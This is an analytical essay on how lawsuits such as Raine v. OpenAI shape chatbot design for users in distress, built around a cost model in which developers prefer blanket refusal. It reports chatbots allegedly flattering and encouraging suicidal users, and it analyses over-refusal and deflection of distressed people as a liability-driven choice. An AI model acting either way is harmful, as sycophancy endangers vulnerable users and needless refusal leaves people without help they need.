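A developer has to detect a user's distress before it can help, and detection leaves a record. In the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), Edelson PC and Tech Justice Law use OpenAI's monitoring as proof of what it knew. They say the system flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The weekly number rose from two or three in December 2024 to more than 20 by April 2025. The lawyers add that ChatGPT's memory held Adam's age and his description of the chatbot as his "primary lifeline". They argue that OpenAI showed "conscious disregard" of a foreseeable risk by letting the conversations continue despite having this information, and they seek punitive damages on that basis.

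Zane Shamblin's parents similarly allege that OpenAI breached its duty of reasonable care in part by accumulating data about his suicidal thoughts, according to McGuireWoods (2025). A company with no classifier and no memory feature would have fewer records for a plaintiff to quote.

Techdirt compares AI companies' position with that of online services before Section 230. Under the ruling in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, a service that moderated its users' posts faced more liability than one that didn't, so the safe legal advice was not to moderate. Techdirt thinks a liability shield for mental health support would remove the same kind of penalty for AI companies that try to help users.

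The comparison is imperfect, because a chatbot developer cannot defeat a failure-to-warn claim just by not knowing about a danger. The Raines' lawyers even fault OpenAI for allegedly not checking whole conversations for worsening distress. They say its technology could do this and would have found textbook warning signs in Adam's conversations.

A developer is therefore more likely to keep its detector and end the conversation whenever the detector reports a risk. In court, a 90% score followed by a hotline number looks far better than the same score followed by another hour of conversation. The developer may also publish less. The Raines' lawyers have already used OpenAI's published test scores against it, and Edelson PC's *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* treats the company's blog post about safeguards weakening over long exchanges as an admission.

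### The price of refusing

The invented developer described earlier has a model that flatters people in distress. Keeping the model leads to ten harms that somebody could sue over, each costing $10m in expected payouts. Retraining it costs $20m and reduces the number of these harms to three.

Suppose the developer can also make the model refuse all such conversations. Refusing loses $1m in revenue and leaves two harms that someone could sue over, perhaps because the model misses a few signs of distress. Refusing also causes 30 harms among the people turned away, none of whom can sue. The last column counts every harm at $10m, whether or not anyone can sue over it.

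| Choice | Harms open to suit | Harms nobody can sue over | Developer's cost with liability | Total social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the model | 10 | 0 | $100m | $100m |
| Retrain it | 3 | 0 | $50m | $50m |
| Refuse | 2 | 30 | $21m ($1m + $20m in payouts) | $321m ($1m + $320m in harm) |

The developer refuses because $21m is less than $50m. Without liability, it would have kept the flattering model at no cost to itself, and the total social cost would have been $100m. The threat of lawsuits more than triples that total in this example.

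Larger payouts would not make retraining cheaper than refusing, because refusing costs $19m less before anyone sues and leads to one fewer payout. Refusing also becomes cheaper than keeping the model unchanged once the expected payout passes $125,000 per harm, because it gives up $1m in revenue to avoid eight payouts. Punitive damages can make up for families who never sue, but they would only increase refusing's cost advantage over retraining.

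Lost revenue could make retraining the cheaper choice, but only if refusing cost the developer more than $30m in revenue, since $30m plus two payouts equals the $50m total for retraining. If each payout were $20m, the lost revenue would have to exceed $40m. Whether a real developer would lose that much probably depends on its product. People come to Character.AI for characters who respond to their feelings, so an app that refused emotional conversations would lose much of its appeal. An assistant that people use mainly for homework and coding might lose very little. Altman's remark that restrictions had made ChatGPT less enjoyable for many users suggests that caution costs OpenAI some revenue, but he gave no figure.

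The 30 harms in the third column almost entirely determine the social result but don't affect the developer's choice. With two such harms instead of 30, refusing would cost society $41m and be the best choice. With three, it would cost $51m and be slightly worse than retraining. With eight, it would be worse than leaving the flattering model alone. So Miers and Yeh need evidence that turning people away harms a fair number of them, as well as a convincing account of why developers would refuse.

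A developer can also turn away some users instead of refusing topics. Public Knowledge, a technology-policy group, criticizes the GUARD Act, a US Senate bill that would ban AI companions for minors, for encouraging this. It argues that companies could operate freely as long as children had no access, with no pressure to make the product safer for everyone else.

Paperwork costs less than either, since a screen telling users not to treat a chatbot as a therapist takes an afternoon to write. Such a warning bears directly on a claim for failure to warn, and if it improves the developer's position in court, the developer has a reason to add it even if it prevents almost no harm. Terms of use can serve the same purpose, and OpenAI has already cited Adam's alleged breach of its terms in its defence.

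### What the plaintiffs ask courts to order

The families' lawyers are asking for some of the refusals that Miers and Yeh fear. In June 2026 Tech Justice Law and its partner firms acted for Kristie Carrier, whose daughter Alice died in July 2025, aged 24. They repeated the Raines' demands for automatic endings to conversations, fixed refusals, warnings and quarterly audits, but left out those about children. Stephanie Gray, who is suing over the death of Austin Gray, wants ChatGPT to end a conversation when suicide or self-harm comes up and to report suicidal thoughts to the user's emergency contacts, according to Courthouse News.

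Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that a plaintiff suing under the name Doe has asked for an order that would stop OpenAI from providing therapy through ChatGPT at all. Other requests are less restrictive. Tech Justice Law asks on behalf of Michael Lines, who survived, for "reasonable safeguards" against harms that arise from the product's design. Those safeguards could include retraining.

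The Raines and Carrier formally demand fixed refusals for questions about methods of suicide and self-harm. A model could meet that demand and still talk for an hour with the man about his divorce. They also demand that conversations end automatically, which is less compatible with engaged help because the model would have to stop responding just when a user disclosed the most.

Elsewhere in the amended complaint, the Raines' lawyers ask for much more. They say OpenAI's most telling failure after the lawsuit was not bringing back what they call a "bright-line rule" against discussing self-harm with users. They describe parental controls, advisory councils and content filters as secondary to that choice, and call OpenAI's explanation about long conversations a distraction from it. They also cite with approval a September 2025 open letter from clinicians that recommended a response very close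 to the bare crisis referral. ChatGPT would answer any expression of suicidal thoughts by stating that it is not human and cannot provide the support needed, and by directing the user to a trusted person or to 988.

The Raines' and Carrier's lawyers allege that OpenAI practised psychology without a licence, because ChatGPT used "open-ended prompting and clinical empathy" to change how people felt and behaved. The engaged answer to the man, which asks whether he is safe and challenges what he believes about his children, might fit that description too. If a court accepted this theory, a developer could break the law through a conversation that only helped the user, and refusing would be the obvious way to comply.

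These demands fit poorly with the same lawyers' complaints about design. The lawyers blame flattery, stored memories, expressions of human feeling and safety testing that lasted a week. Automatic endings would leave all of that in place in any conversation that did not trigger them, such as the last exchange that Megan Garcia quotes, which never mentioned death.

The Raines' evidence also does not establish that engagement itself was the fault. Their lawyers quote a reply in which ChatGPT allegedly told Adam that he did not owe anyone his survival. They say it followed OpenAI's February 2025 instructions to acknowledge feelings, offer reassurance and keep talking. But OpenAI also instructed the model to avoid "normalizing harmful behavior" and to guide people towards further help, and the quoted reply did neither. The lawyers can reasonably answer that a model told never to quit a conversation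 may keep going when its other instructions fail.

The rules of proof may explain why lawyers ask for refusals. They can present refusal as a reasonable alternative design because ChatGPT already refused to reproduce copyrighted books, and OpenAI's 2022 guidelines called for it to refuse self-harm content. McGuireWoods reports that Shamblin's parents likewise name refusal, termination and stronger crisis escalation as the safer alternatives. It's much harder to specify a less sycophantic model for a jury and prove that it would have saved a particular person.

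The deleted refusal rule also supports the claim for punitive damages. *News Alert* (2025), a press summary of the Raines' amended complaint, lists the rule changes under "From 'Refuse' to 'Engage'" and presents them as moving the case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. Lawyers can therefore have good reasons to centre a case on refusal even if they think sycophancy caused more of the harm.

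State attorneys general, who did not have to prove that a missing precaution caused a death, asked for different changes. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* describes a letter that 42 of them sent to AI companies in late 2025. They asked for policies and training on sycophantic and delusional outputs, more safety testing, recall procedures, and for decisions about model safety to be kept separate from decisions about revenue. Most of these changes bear more directly on how a model tends to behave than automatically ending a conversation does.

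### What surveys of users show

Miers and Yeh rely on two surveys to argue that refusal would take away something valuable. In one, *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024), Maples, Cerit and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion app. Thirty of them (3%) wrote, unprompted, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide.

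The researchers collected the data in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release. They emailed randomly chosen users from the app's list, accepted only adult students who had used Replika for more than a month, and gave each a $20 gift card. The survey therefore excluded people who had quickly given up the app and anyone who had died. It also had no control group of non-users, and the 30 reports are people's own accounts of what would otherwise have happened. These accounts deserve attention, but they cannot show how many deaths the app prevented or contributed to.

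Miers and Yeh also write that most of the students described Replika as a friend or confidant, and that many reported positive life changes. Maples and colleagues coded friendship or companionship as an outcome for 501 of the 1,006 students, just under half. About 24% reported positive life changes, and 37% reported no positive outcome. The researchers warned that, because of selection bias, others should study the findings further before drawing conclusions.

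Techdirt acknowledges that the survey's data are old and self-reported, but it overstates the survey's standing by saying it appeared in *Nature* rather than *npj Mental Health Research*. Techdirt is right that the researchers came from Stanford and not from Replika, and their *Author Correction* (2024) names a Stanford institute as the funder.

More important than these limits, Replika at the time immediately referred anyone who used keywords about depression, suicidal thoughts or abuse to human help, including the US crisis hotline. It also had conversation scripts written by clinical psychologists. The 30 students were crediting a product that made the kind of automatic referral Miers and Yeh worry about, but that could also continue the conversation. So Miers and Yeh's best evidence for engaged help is also evidence that a chatbot can be both cautious and engaged.

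The other survey is broader. For *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Bozick and colleagues (2025) questioned 1,058 people aged 12 to 21 in February and March 2025, using panels that represent American households. Of the respondents, 13.1% had asked a chatbot for advice or help when feeling "sad, angry, or nervous", and 92.7% of those who had asked called the advice somewhat or very helpful.

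That last figure probably rests on only about a hundred people, because few respondents had sought such advice and the researchers gave extra weight to a small group of older ones. Black respondents were much less likely than white ones to call the advice helpful. The researchers did not ask about diagnosed mental illness or what advice people had sought, so a 13-year-old nervous about an exam and a man thinking of killing himself could both have answered yes.

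Asking users whether a chatbot helped has another problem. If the plaintiffs are right about sycophancy, people enjoy being agreed with, so a harmful answer may well feel helpful at the time. These surveys show that many users would miss the conversations, but not how often a good conversation prevented harm, which is what the 30 invented harms stand for.

### How distressed people receive a hotline number

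Some of the best support for Miers and Yeh comes from people who have looked for help online while suicidal. Biddle, Derges and colleagues (2020), in *Online help for people with suicidal thoughts provided by charities*, interviewed 53 British adults between 2014 and 2016, 34 of whom described a suicide attempt. Most criticised websites for mainly referring them to a doctor or a telephone line. One hospital patient said, "They don't actually help you on the site, they help you find the help." Many had already tried those services, could not talk privately at home, or could not face a call.

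The participants wanted immediate, responsive help where they already were, such as live chat or a moderated forum. This resembles the case for a chatbot, but Biddle and colleagues were studying charity and health service websites, years before people could talk to a modern language model. They also chose people who had used the internet in connection with suicidal feelings, many of whom had already found offline help inadequate. When those feelings were most acute, most participants avoided or ignored help material altogether, so better wording might not have reached them.

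Other researchers have heard more positive views of referrals. *Young People's Perceptions of Signposting in a Digital Mental Health Helpline* includes 106 comments from users about being directed to other services, of which 72% were positive and 28% negative. People valued suggestions that suited their age, location and problem. The comments came from 97 of the 358 people who had received a referral, and the others may have felt differently.

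*Experiences of Social Media Platforms’ Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content* reports mixed responses to help messages on social media. Some participants welcomed the range of options, while others objected to helplines that did not serve the United Kingdom. One thought that advice to take time away from a screen might help with moderate depression, but that a suggestion to "explore activities that make you happy" would do little for someone planning to die. However, participants were reading sample messages in an interview, and someone in distress may react differently.

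The conversation around an emergency number may matter as much as the number. In *The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions*, a small interview study of people who had used digital mental health tools, 11 of 15 participants had received emergency numbers. One was glad of them on bad nights, while another called them "boilerplate". People who had found the tool helpful generally welcomed the referral, and those frustrated by the tool found the referral insincere. The study could not establish which opinion shaped the other, because it had so few participants and the two opinions were so closely linked.

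Miers and Yeh recommend Question, Persuade, Refer, an approach that builds trust and open dialogue before offering help and still ends with a referral. Their objection is strongest against a chatbot that gives a crisis line number at the first sad remark and then stops. None of these interview studies followed people afterwards to compare those who got only a number with those who also got a conversation, so we cannot use them to judge whether the 30 harms in the invented example should be three or 300.

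## The argument that refusing can itself create liability

The hypothetical developer chose refusal because none of the 30 people harmed by its refusals could sue. In *Defensive AI*, David Gringras, a physician at Harvard's school of public health, argues that the law already allows some suits over withheld help. He accepts that a company that trains its model to disclose less about medical dangers will face fewer suits over wrong answers, but he expects it to face more suits over dangers the model detected and didn't disclose.

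He also thinks those suits would be harder for a company to defend against, because it can hardly call a pattern it trained into the model an unforeseeable error, as it can with a wrong answer. He concludes that the legally safest model gives the information it has, explains how certain that information is, and recommends seeing a doctor when appropriate.

Gringras writes only about medical information. In his main example, a woman tells a chatbot she has persistent headaches, trouble with her peripheral vision and unexplained weight loss. The chatbot replies that headaches are common and screens strain the eyes, and she closes the tab reassured. When a doctor describes the same symptoms, the chatbot names a pituitary tumour as a main concern and recommends an MRI scan.

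### How an offer of help becomes a duty

American law does not generally require anyone to rescue a stranger, so the woman cannot win just by showing that the developer could have helped her.

Gringras relies on an exception called the voluntary undertaking rule, set out in section 323 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law. The rule applies to anyone who starts providing a service that they should recognise as necessary for another person's protection. They are liable for physical harm resulting from their carelessness in providing it if the carelessness increased the risk of that harm, or if the other person suffered the harm because they relied on the help.

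He argues that the developer had no obligation to answer health questions but took on a service when it chose to answer them. He considers the reply careless because the model could recognise the danger and played it down. To show that the reply increased the woman's risk, he compares her with someone who got no answer. That person would still be worried and more likely to see a doctor, whereas the chatbot's reassurance "crowded out" the woman's worry. If she put off an appointment because she trusted the reply, he argues, she also relied on it.

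He illustrates increased risk with *Zelenko v. Gimbel Bros* (1935), a New York case about a woman who fell ill in a department store. Staff took her to the store's infirmary and, according to the plaintiff, kept her there for six hours without medical care. Judge Latter assumed that the store could lawfully have left her where she fell. He reasoned that some bystander "influenced more by charity than by legalistic duty" would then have called an ambulance, but the store had moved her where no bystander could help. Latter was ruling only on a motion, so he did not decide what had happened in the infirmary.

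Gringras cites *Florence v. Goldberg*, a 1978 New York case, on reliance. Police had guarded a school crossing for so long that parents let their children walk alone, and a car hit a child one day when the guard was absent. The court held the city liable. Gringras compares a chatbot's disclaimer to a sign at the crossing that denies responsibility while the guard stands beside it in uniform.

Courts apply the rule beyond medicine. Advocate Magazine's *Absent a special relationship between plaintiff and defendant* describes a California appeal in which the court left a trial to decide whether a host had undertaken to stop a drunk guest from driving. But the plaintiff has to show more than an unhelpful encounter. The law firm Severson & Werson reports the case of a driver who repeatedly told paramedics after a crash that she was unhurt and wanted no help. They warned her that she should go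 to hospital and left, and she later had a stroke. Her claim failed because she had not alleged that they undertook to help her and made her risk worse.

### The fuller answer given to doctors

Gringras also argues that withholding a medical warning can be a design defect. Plaintiffs usually have to describe a safer design that the company never built. Here, he says, the company has already built it, because the same model gives doctors the fuller answer. A lawyer could pose as a doctor, ask the model the woman's question again, and show the jury both replies.

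Gringras (2026) presents the two theories as alternatives in a revised abstract from April. The undertaking rule would apply if a court treats the chatbot as a service, and design defect would apply if the court treats it as a product. OpenAI could therefore defeat strict product liability by establishing that ChatGPT is a service and still face the undertaking claim.

The design theory depends on the two replies answering the same question. In *IatroBench* (2026), Gringras tested models on paired medical questions, one framed as from a patient and the other as from a doctor. In the later version of the paper, Gringras acknowledges that the paired questions also differ in wording, in whether a clinician is present and in at least one clinical detail. A developer could reply that the model had answered a different question. The developer could add that a doctor can check the advice and monitor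 the patient, so an answer that is safe to give a doctor may be dangerous for someone alone at home. Gringras replies that many people who ask a chatbot have no doctor to turn to.

Fuller answers can also lead to lawsuits. In one of his pairs, a model gave a psychiatrist a schedule for taking a patient off a sedative but refused to give the patient one. The parents of Bowen Wan, the engineer with epilepsy, are suing OpenAI because ChatGPT allegedly gave her a schedule for coming off her medication. They say OpenAI could have made ChatGPT answer every prompt with a firm warning that it was not a licensed doctor, according to TRT Haber's *ChatGPT'nin yanlış yönlendirmesi sonucu nöbet geçirerek ölen kadının ebeveynleri OpenAI'a dava açtı*.

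Gringras could answer that Wan received bad advice rather than full advice, since ChatGPT allegedly also told her that her symptoms were not seizures. But refusing appeals to developers because they cannot be certain that a model trained to give fuller advice will always give correct advice.

The closest real case to the woman with headaches is probably that of Scott Winters, a Florida pastor. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports his allegation that ChatGPT's inaccurate advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs. According to MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed him* (2026), his lawyer says a doctor who gave such advice would be guilty of malpractice, and OpenAI replies that ChatGPT "is not a doctor".

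OpenAI's reply does not rule out a claim of ordinary negligence. In a ruling published by New York Courts (2018), an appeals court treated the failure to tell a patient or his doctor about a mass on his chest X-ray as ordinary negligence, not malpractice. According to ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*, however, Winters wants comprehensive warnings rather than more informative answers, and he wants OpenAI to pause its health product, ChatGPT Health, until independent auditors have examined it.

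### Whether the theory covers suicidal users

Gringras's argument about increased risk works better against half-answers than against refusals. In his comparison, the woman who gets no answer is better off because she stays worried. A chatbot that immediately tells a distressed man it cannot help and gives him a crisis line number has not reassured him, and it has undertaken very little. A developer could therefore reduce its exposure under section 323 by making its chatbot refuse earlier and more plainly.

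The theory fits better if the chatbot has already been helping. Suppose the man in the earlier example has talked to it every night for months and has stopped confiding in his friends. One night he writes that his children would be better off without him, and the chatbot ends the conversation. He may have relied on it as the parents relied on the crossing guard, and a court might find that the developer left him worse off than before he started using it. If so, the automatic endings that the Raines and Kristie Carrier want courts to order would carry a legal risk. The developer could avoid that risk by training the model to help him well, but it could also train the model to refuse emotional conversations from the first night so that he never comes to rely on them.

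California precedent may also weigh against liability for refusing. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the state's supreme court held that pastors who had counselled a young man before his suicide had no legal duty to refer him to a mental health professional. A developer would argue that it owes its users no greater duty than the pastors owed him.

#### Who would sue, and how they would prove causation

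A patient who survives a late diagnosis learns from it what the chatbot left out, but a family bereaved by suicide has no such clue. Someone who survived an attempt could at least describe how the refusal affected them. So far, plaintiffs seem to have complained that a chatbot failed to offer help mainly when they also complained about harmful conversations. The suit over the Greenwich murder-suicide, for instance, alleges that ChatGPT both intensified Stein-Erik Soelberg's crisis and failed to guide him towards professional help, according to Hindustan Times.

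The family would also have to prove that a better reply would have made a difference. Gringras points to three medical rulings that could make this easier:

- *Hamil v. Bashline* (Pennsylvania, 1978) let a plaintiff rely on proof that careless treatment had increased the risk of harm.
- *Herskovits v. Group Health Cooperative* (Washington, 1983) allowed a claim for a lost chance, after a missed diagnosis had cut a patient's chance of survival from 39% to 25%.
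- *Canterbury v. Spence* (D.C. Circuit, 1972) asked what a prudent person would have decided with the missing information.

These rulings would probably help a family less after a suicide. The court in *Herskovits* had survival figures, but nobody has comparable figures for a man who receives a phone number and a man who receives an hour of sensible conversation. The prudent-person test is also hard to apply to someone whose crisis has affected his judgement, and states differ on how far they relax the ordinary rules of causation. Gringras rightly says that transcripts remove much of the usual dispute over what was said. But rerunning the model shows only what else it might have written, and the family has to prove what the man would have done after reading it.

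#### Whether a crisis referral is reasonable care

A developer whose chatbot promptly referred a user to crisis services would have a good defence. California's SB 243 requires such referrals, and obeying a statute helps to show that a company took reasonable care, though it does not usually prove it. The families' own lawyers have named ending the conversation and escalating to crisis services as safer designs, and a defence lawyer could read their statements to the jury. A crisis referral also at least tells the user how to get an ambulance, which is the help that the woman in *Zelenko* missed.

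Even Gringras's benchmark offers the defence some support. He and a second physician each gave a zero for omission harm to a reply that refused a patient's request and referred her elsewhere. Their scoring guide limits the penalty for any reply with one workable next step, so the scores partly reflect the guide.

Referring a user to a crisis line looks less reasonable if the user has already explained why it won't work. He may have called the line an hour ago, or live in a country where the number does not connect. A developer whose model just repeats the number has ignored information that a careful person would have used.

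### The duty to warn

Plaintiffs have already sued OpenAI over its conduct after cutting off a user. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its safety system flagged conversations about gun violence, but had not told the police.

Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) describes 41 suits over a shooting, filed in federal court in California by survivors, victims' relatives, the provincial government and the school district. The plaintiffs say two employees who reviewed the shooter's account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says the case did not meet its threshold for notifying police. Claims Journal (2026) quotes the allegation that the company made a "conscious decision"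 to stay silent. Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that 30 of the complaints accuse executives of protecting OpenAI's public image.

OpenAI was sued even though it had closed the user's account, which is about as complete a refusal as a developer can make. But the plaintiffs say OpenAI should have called the police, which it could have done without its model handling the conversations any better.

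The argument relies partly on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which Lior (2026) explains in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*. A patient at a university hospital told his doctors that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff, and later did. California's supreme court held that a therapist who determines, or "should determine," that a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person must take reasonable care to protect that person. Under current California law, therapists can meet this duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the potential victim and the police. Lior counts 29 states that impose a duty of this kind and another 17 that permit therapists to warn.

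*OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the court on 18 November 2026 it should not be held to the standard for psychotherapists. According to Infobae, its lawyers argued that OpenAI, Altman and ChatGPT are not licensed psychotherapists under California law. They also said that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, which matters because the *Tarasoff* duty protects identifiable people. They invoked the First Amendment and argued again that ChatGPT is a service.

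Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley may never decide the point. On 17 December she is due to hear OpenAI's separate request to send the suits to British Columbia, where the company says most of the witnesses and evidence are located (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026). *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also renewed its attempt to end the Florida State University suits after the plaintiffs amended them.

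If a court imposed a duty on OpenAI, the effect on its models would depend on the court's reason for imposing it. If the duty were based on ChatGPT's resemblance to a therapist, engaging with users to help them would increase OpenAI's legal risk, because every question the model asked about a user's feelings would strengthen the resemblance. OpenAI would then have a reason to make the model deflect. If the duty were based on what the company knew, monitoring would increase the risk instead.

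Lior warns that a broad duty could push companies either to watch users more closely or to stop monitoring so that they know less. She expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance, and the *Tarasoff* rule supports that view because it covers dangers a therapist "should determine" as well as those the therapist does determine. One of the Florida complaints already blames OpenAI for a chatbot that either "failed to connect the dots" or was never designed to recognise the threat.

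If OpenAI wins, it can monitor conversations with less fear of taking on a legal duty to strangers, but it will have less reason to act on what it finds. Users' families could still cite the company's warnings as evidence, as the Raines do. Jonathan Gavalas's father, who is suing Google, alleges that its Gemini chatbot encouraged his son to take his own life and that Google's systems flagged the account 38 times in five weeks without restricting it.

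Lior suggests that a duty to protect might extend to self-harm, with users naming an emergency contact in advance. Such a duty could save someone the model had failed to help, but it might also stop people from telling the chatbot how they feel. The company could comply without retraining the model.

### What omission liability would do to the price of refusing

In the cost example, refusing costs the developer $21m and retraining costs $50m. Suppose that a share *r* of the 30 harms from refusal now leads to payouts of $10m each. Refusing then costs

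$21m + (30 × $10m × *r*) = $21m + $300m × *r*.

Retraining is cheaper once this exceeds $50m, which happens when *r* is above 29/300, or about 9.7%. Three successful claims out of the 30 would be enough.

With omission liability, larger payouts also make retraining easier to justify. When nobody could sue over a refusal, punitive damages only increased refusal's cost advantage. If every payout doubles to $20m, refusing costs $41m plus $600m times *r*, and retraining costs $80m. The threshold above which retraining is cheaper falls to an *r* of 6.5%.

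Even 9.7% may be hard to reach, because *r* includes only people who discover the harm, sue, and prove both carelessness and causation. Courts would also award far less than $10m for many of the harms. If these awards averaged $1m while the other payouts stayed at $10m, about 97% of the harms would have to lead to successful claims before retraining became cheaper. The developer could also lower *r* without retraining the model, by having it refuse from the first message and checking that the crisis number works where the user lives.

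## What OpenAI and Character.AI changed, and whether the lawsuits caused it

The invented developer had to choose between keeping its model, retraining it and refusing, but real companies can combine these options. OpenAI retrained ChatGPT's default model within six weeks of the Raines' lawsuit, and around the same time it added alerts to parents and began routing some conversations to other models. Character.AI first added notices and filters. A year after Megan Garcia sued, it announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters.

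The table lists the main changes and how far each one reaches into the conversation.

| Date | Company | Change | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI | Crisis-line pop-up, limits on sexual chat for minors | Notice and filter |
| December 2024 | Character.AI | Separate model for teenagers, reminder after an hour | Different model, filter and notice |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Took back a flattering update to GPT-4o | Withdrawal |
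| September 2025 | OpenAI | Parental controls | Access limit and alerts |
| September and October 2025 | OpenAI | Sent sensitive messages to other models | Monitoring and routing |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Updated GPT-5 with clinicians' help | Retraining |
| November 2025 | Character.AI | Ended open-ended chat for under-18s | Access limit |
| January 2026 | OpenAI | Began estimating users' ages | Access limit |
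| February 2026 | OpenAI | Retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Withdrawal |
| May 2026 | OpenAI | Trained ChatGPT on context, carried safety notes between chats | Retraining and monitoring |

### OpenAI before the Raines sued

OpenAI first corrected a flattering model before anyone had sued it over a death. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that praised users so much that they mocked it online, and within four days it began rolling the update back. OpenAI said that its training had given too much weight to users' immediate approval, such as thumbs-up ratings, and that it had not tested specifically for sycophancy before the release.

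Ridicule therefore changed a model's behavior faster than any court could have. But OpenAI only restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, apparently the one that Adam Raine's parents blame for his death.

Some of the work behind the retraining also predates the Raines' suit. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, nineteen days before they filed. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company said at the launch that it was working on better tests and stronger safety for users in mental and emotional distress. The Raines' suit cannot have started that work. Garcia's might have contributed, since it was ten months old by then and Judge Conway had let most of it proceed in May, which gave OpenAI's lawyers good reason to expect that the company would be sued too.

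### The plan of September 2025

On 2 September, a week after the Raines sued, OpenAI published a plan for the next 120 days in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). The plan built on its post from the day of the lawsuit, in which OpenAI had promised interventions for more people in crisis, easier access to emergency services, links to trusted contacts and stronger protections for teenagers.

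The most specific part of the plan was parental controls. Parents would be able to link their account to that of a child aged 13 or over, turn off memory and chat history, and receive an alert when ChatGPT detected that the child was in acute distress. Rules about how the model should answer teenagers would be on by default. OpenAI launched the controls at the end of the month.

Much of this resembles what the Raines want a court to order, but their lawsuit more plausibly affected when OpenAI announced the controls, and perhaps how fast it finished them, than whether it built them. OpenAI wrote that the work was "already underway" and that it had begun building features for families earlier in the year. A company accused of carelessness would want to say so, but it is hard to believe that anyone designed linked accounts and distress alerts in a week.

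OpenAI also planned for ChatGPT to switch to a reasoning model when it detected signs of acute distress, whichever model the user had picked. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and OpenAI said its tests showed that they follow safety rules more consistently and are harder to manipulate.

Routing is an external safeguard, but it can help a lot if the second model handles distress better. However, routing depends on the detector, which could miss a message like the last one Garcia quotes from her son.

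### Retraining with clinicians

OpenAI deployed its retrained GPT-5 on 3 October 2025 and described the work later that month in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The retraining covered conversations with signs of psychosis or mania, conversations about suicide and self-harm, and conversations in which a user seemed to depend on ChatGPT at the expense of relationships with other people.

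The company wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies for each kind and checked them with outside experts. It then trained the model further and measured its replies against the guides. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners took part over several months. Some wrote ideal replies for training, while others rated the model's answers or gave general advice.

OpenAI also revised the Model Spec to instruct the model to respect users' relationships with other people, avoid affirming unfounded beliefs that might be linked to distress, and notice indirect signs of suicide risk. These changes address the families' complaints about sycophancy much more directly than a hotline banner does. The Decoder called the revision a shift from OpenAI's earlier push to make ChatGPT more empathetic and human-like.

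In one of OpenAI's published examples, a frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The model's response includes a plain statement that no aircraft can do that, a grounding exercise, a suggestion to contact a friend or a doctor, the 988 number, and a question about what frightens him most. OpenAI picked the example, so it is evidence that the company wanted the model to engage with and help such users rather than refuse, but not of how often the model does so.

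The first column below gives OpenAI's estimate of how much unsatisfactory replies fell in real use. The second gives the pass rates of the August and October versions of GPT-5 on automated tests of more than 1,000 hard conversations for each subject. The third gives the reduction in undesired replies that clinicians found in the new model compared with GPT-4o.

| Subject | Unsatisfactory replies in real use | Automated test | Undesired replies, rated by clinicians |
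|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusion | down 65% | 27% to 92% | down 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | down 65% | 77% to 91% | down 52% |
| Emotional reliance | down about 80% | 50% to 97% | down 42% |

OpenAI also reported that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a new test made up of long conversations that models were likely to fail. The test is directly relevant to the Raines' allegation that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely on single messages.

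These figures probably reflect a real improvement, but OpenAI evaluated its own model. It decided what counted as a good reply, trained the model to give such replies, and used language models to mark the automated tests. The clinicians who rated the replies belonged to the same network as those who had written the ideal replies. They agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, which is reasonable for a question on which experts differ, but any single rating is still open to considerable doubt.

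The automated tests also exaggerate the contrast for psychosis and emotional reliance. OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models were handling badly, so the August version was bound to score poorly. For real use, OpenAI gave no starting failure rate, so a 65% reduction could mean failures fell from 10% of sensitive conversations to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

The scores may also fail to detect over-refusal. In the blog post, the 92% and 97% are the shares of replies that complied with OpenAI's "desired behaviors". The addendum gives scores of 0.926 and 0.976 on the same two subjects, but there they measure whether the model avoided content that OpenAI's policies disallow. These look like the same results. If so, a model could score well by avoiding harmful content even if it said nothing useful, and the two-line referral to a crisis line would presumably pass. The addendum also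 doesn't separately measure how often the new model refused or deflected someone it could have helped.

Even after an improvement like this, the number of bad responses is still large. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It claimed 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people. If the model responded badly to only 1% of them, that would be 12,000 people a week.

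### Looser rules for adults

In late September 2025, people who had chosen GPT-4o complained that ChatGPT was switching them to a stricter model without notice whenever they wrote something emotional. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, replied that the switch applied to one message at a time and that ChatGPT would name the model in use if asked.

Those complaints are relevant to over-refusal, but they don't show how much of it there was. An adult who mentions a bad week and gets a noticeably cooler reply may well stop talking, and she may be right that nothing she wrote called for caution. But if the plaintiffs are right about GPT-4o, some of what these users missed was flattery, and counting angry posts can't show how much of the anger was about that and how much was about unnecessary caution.

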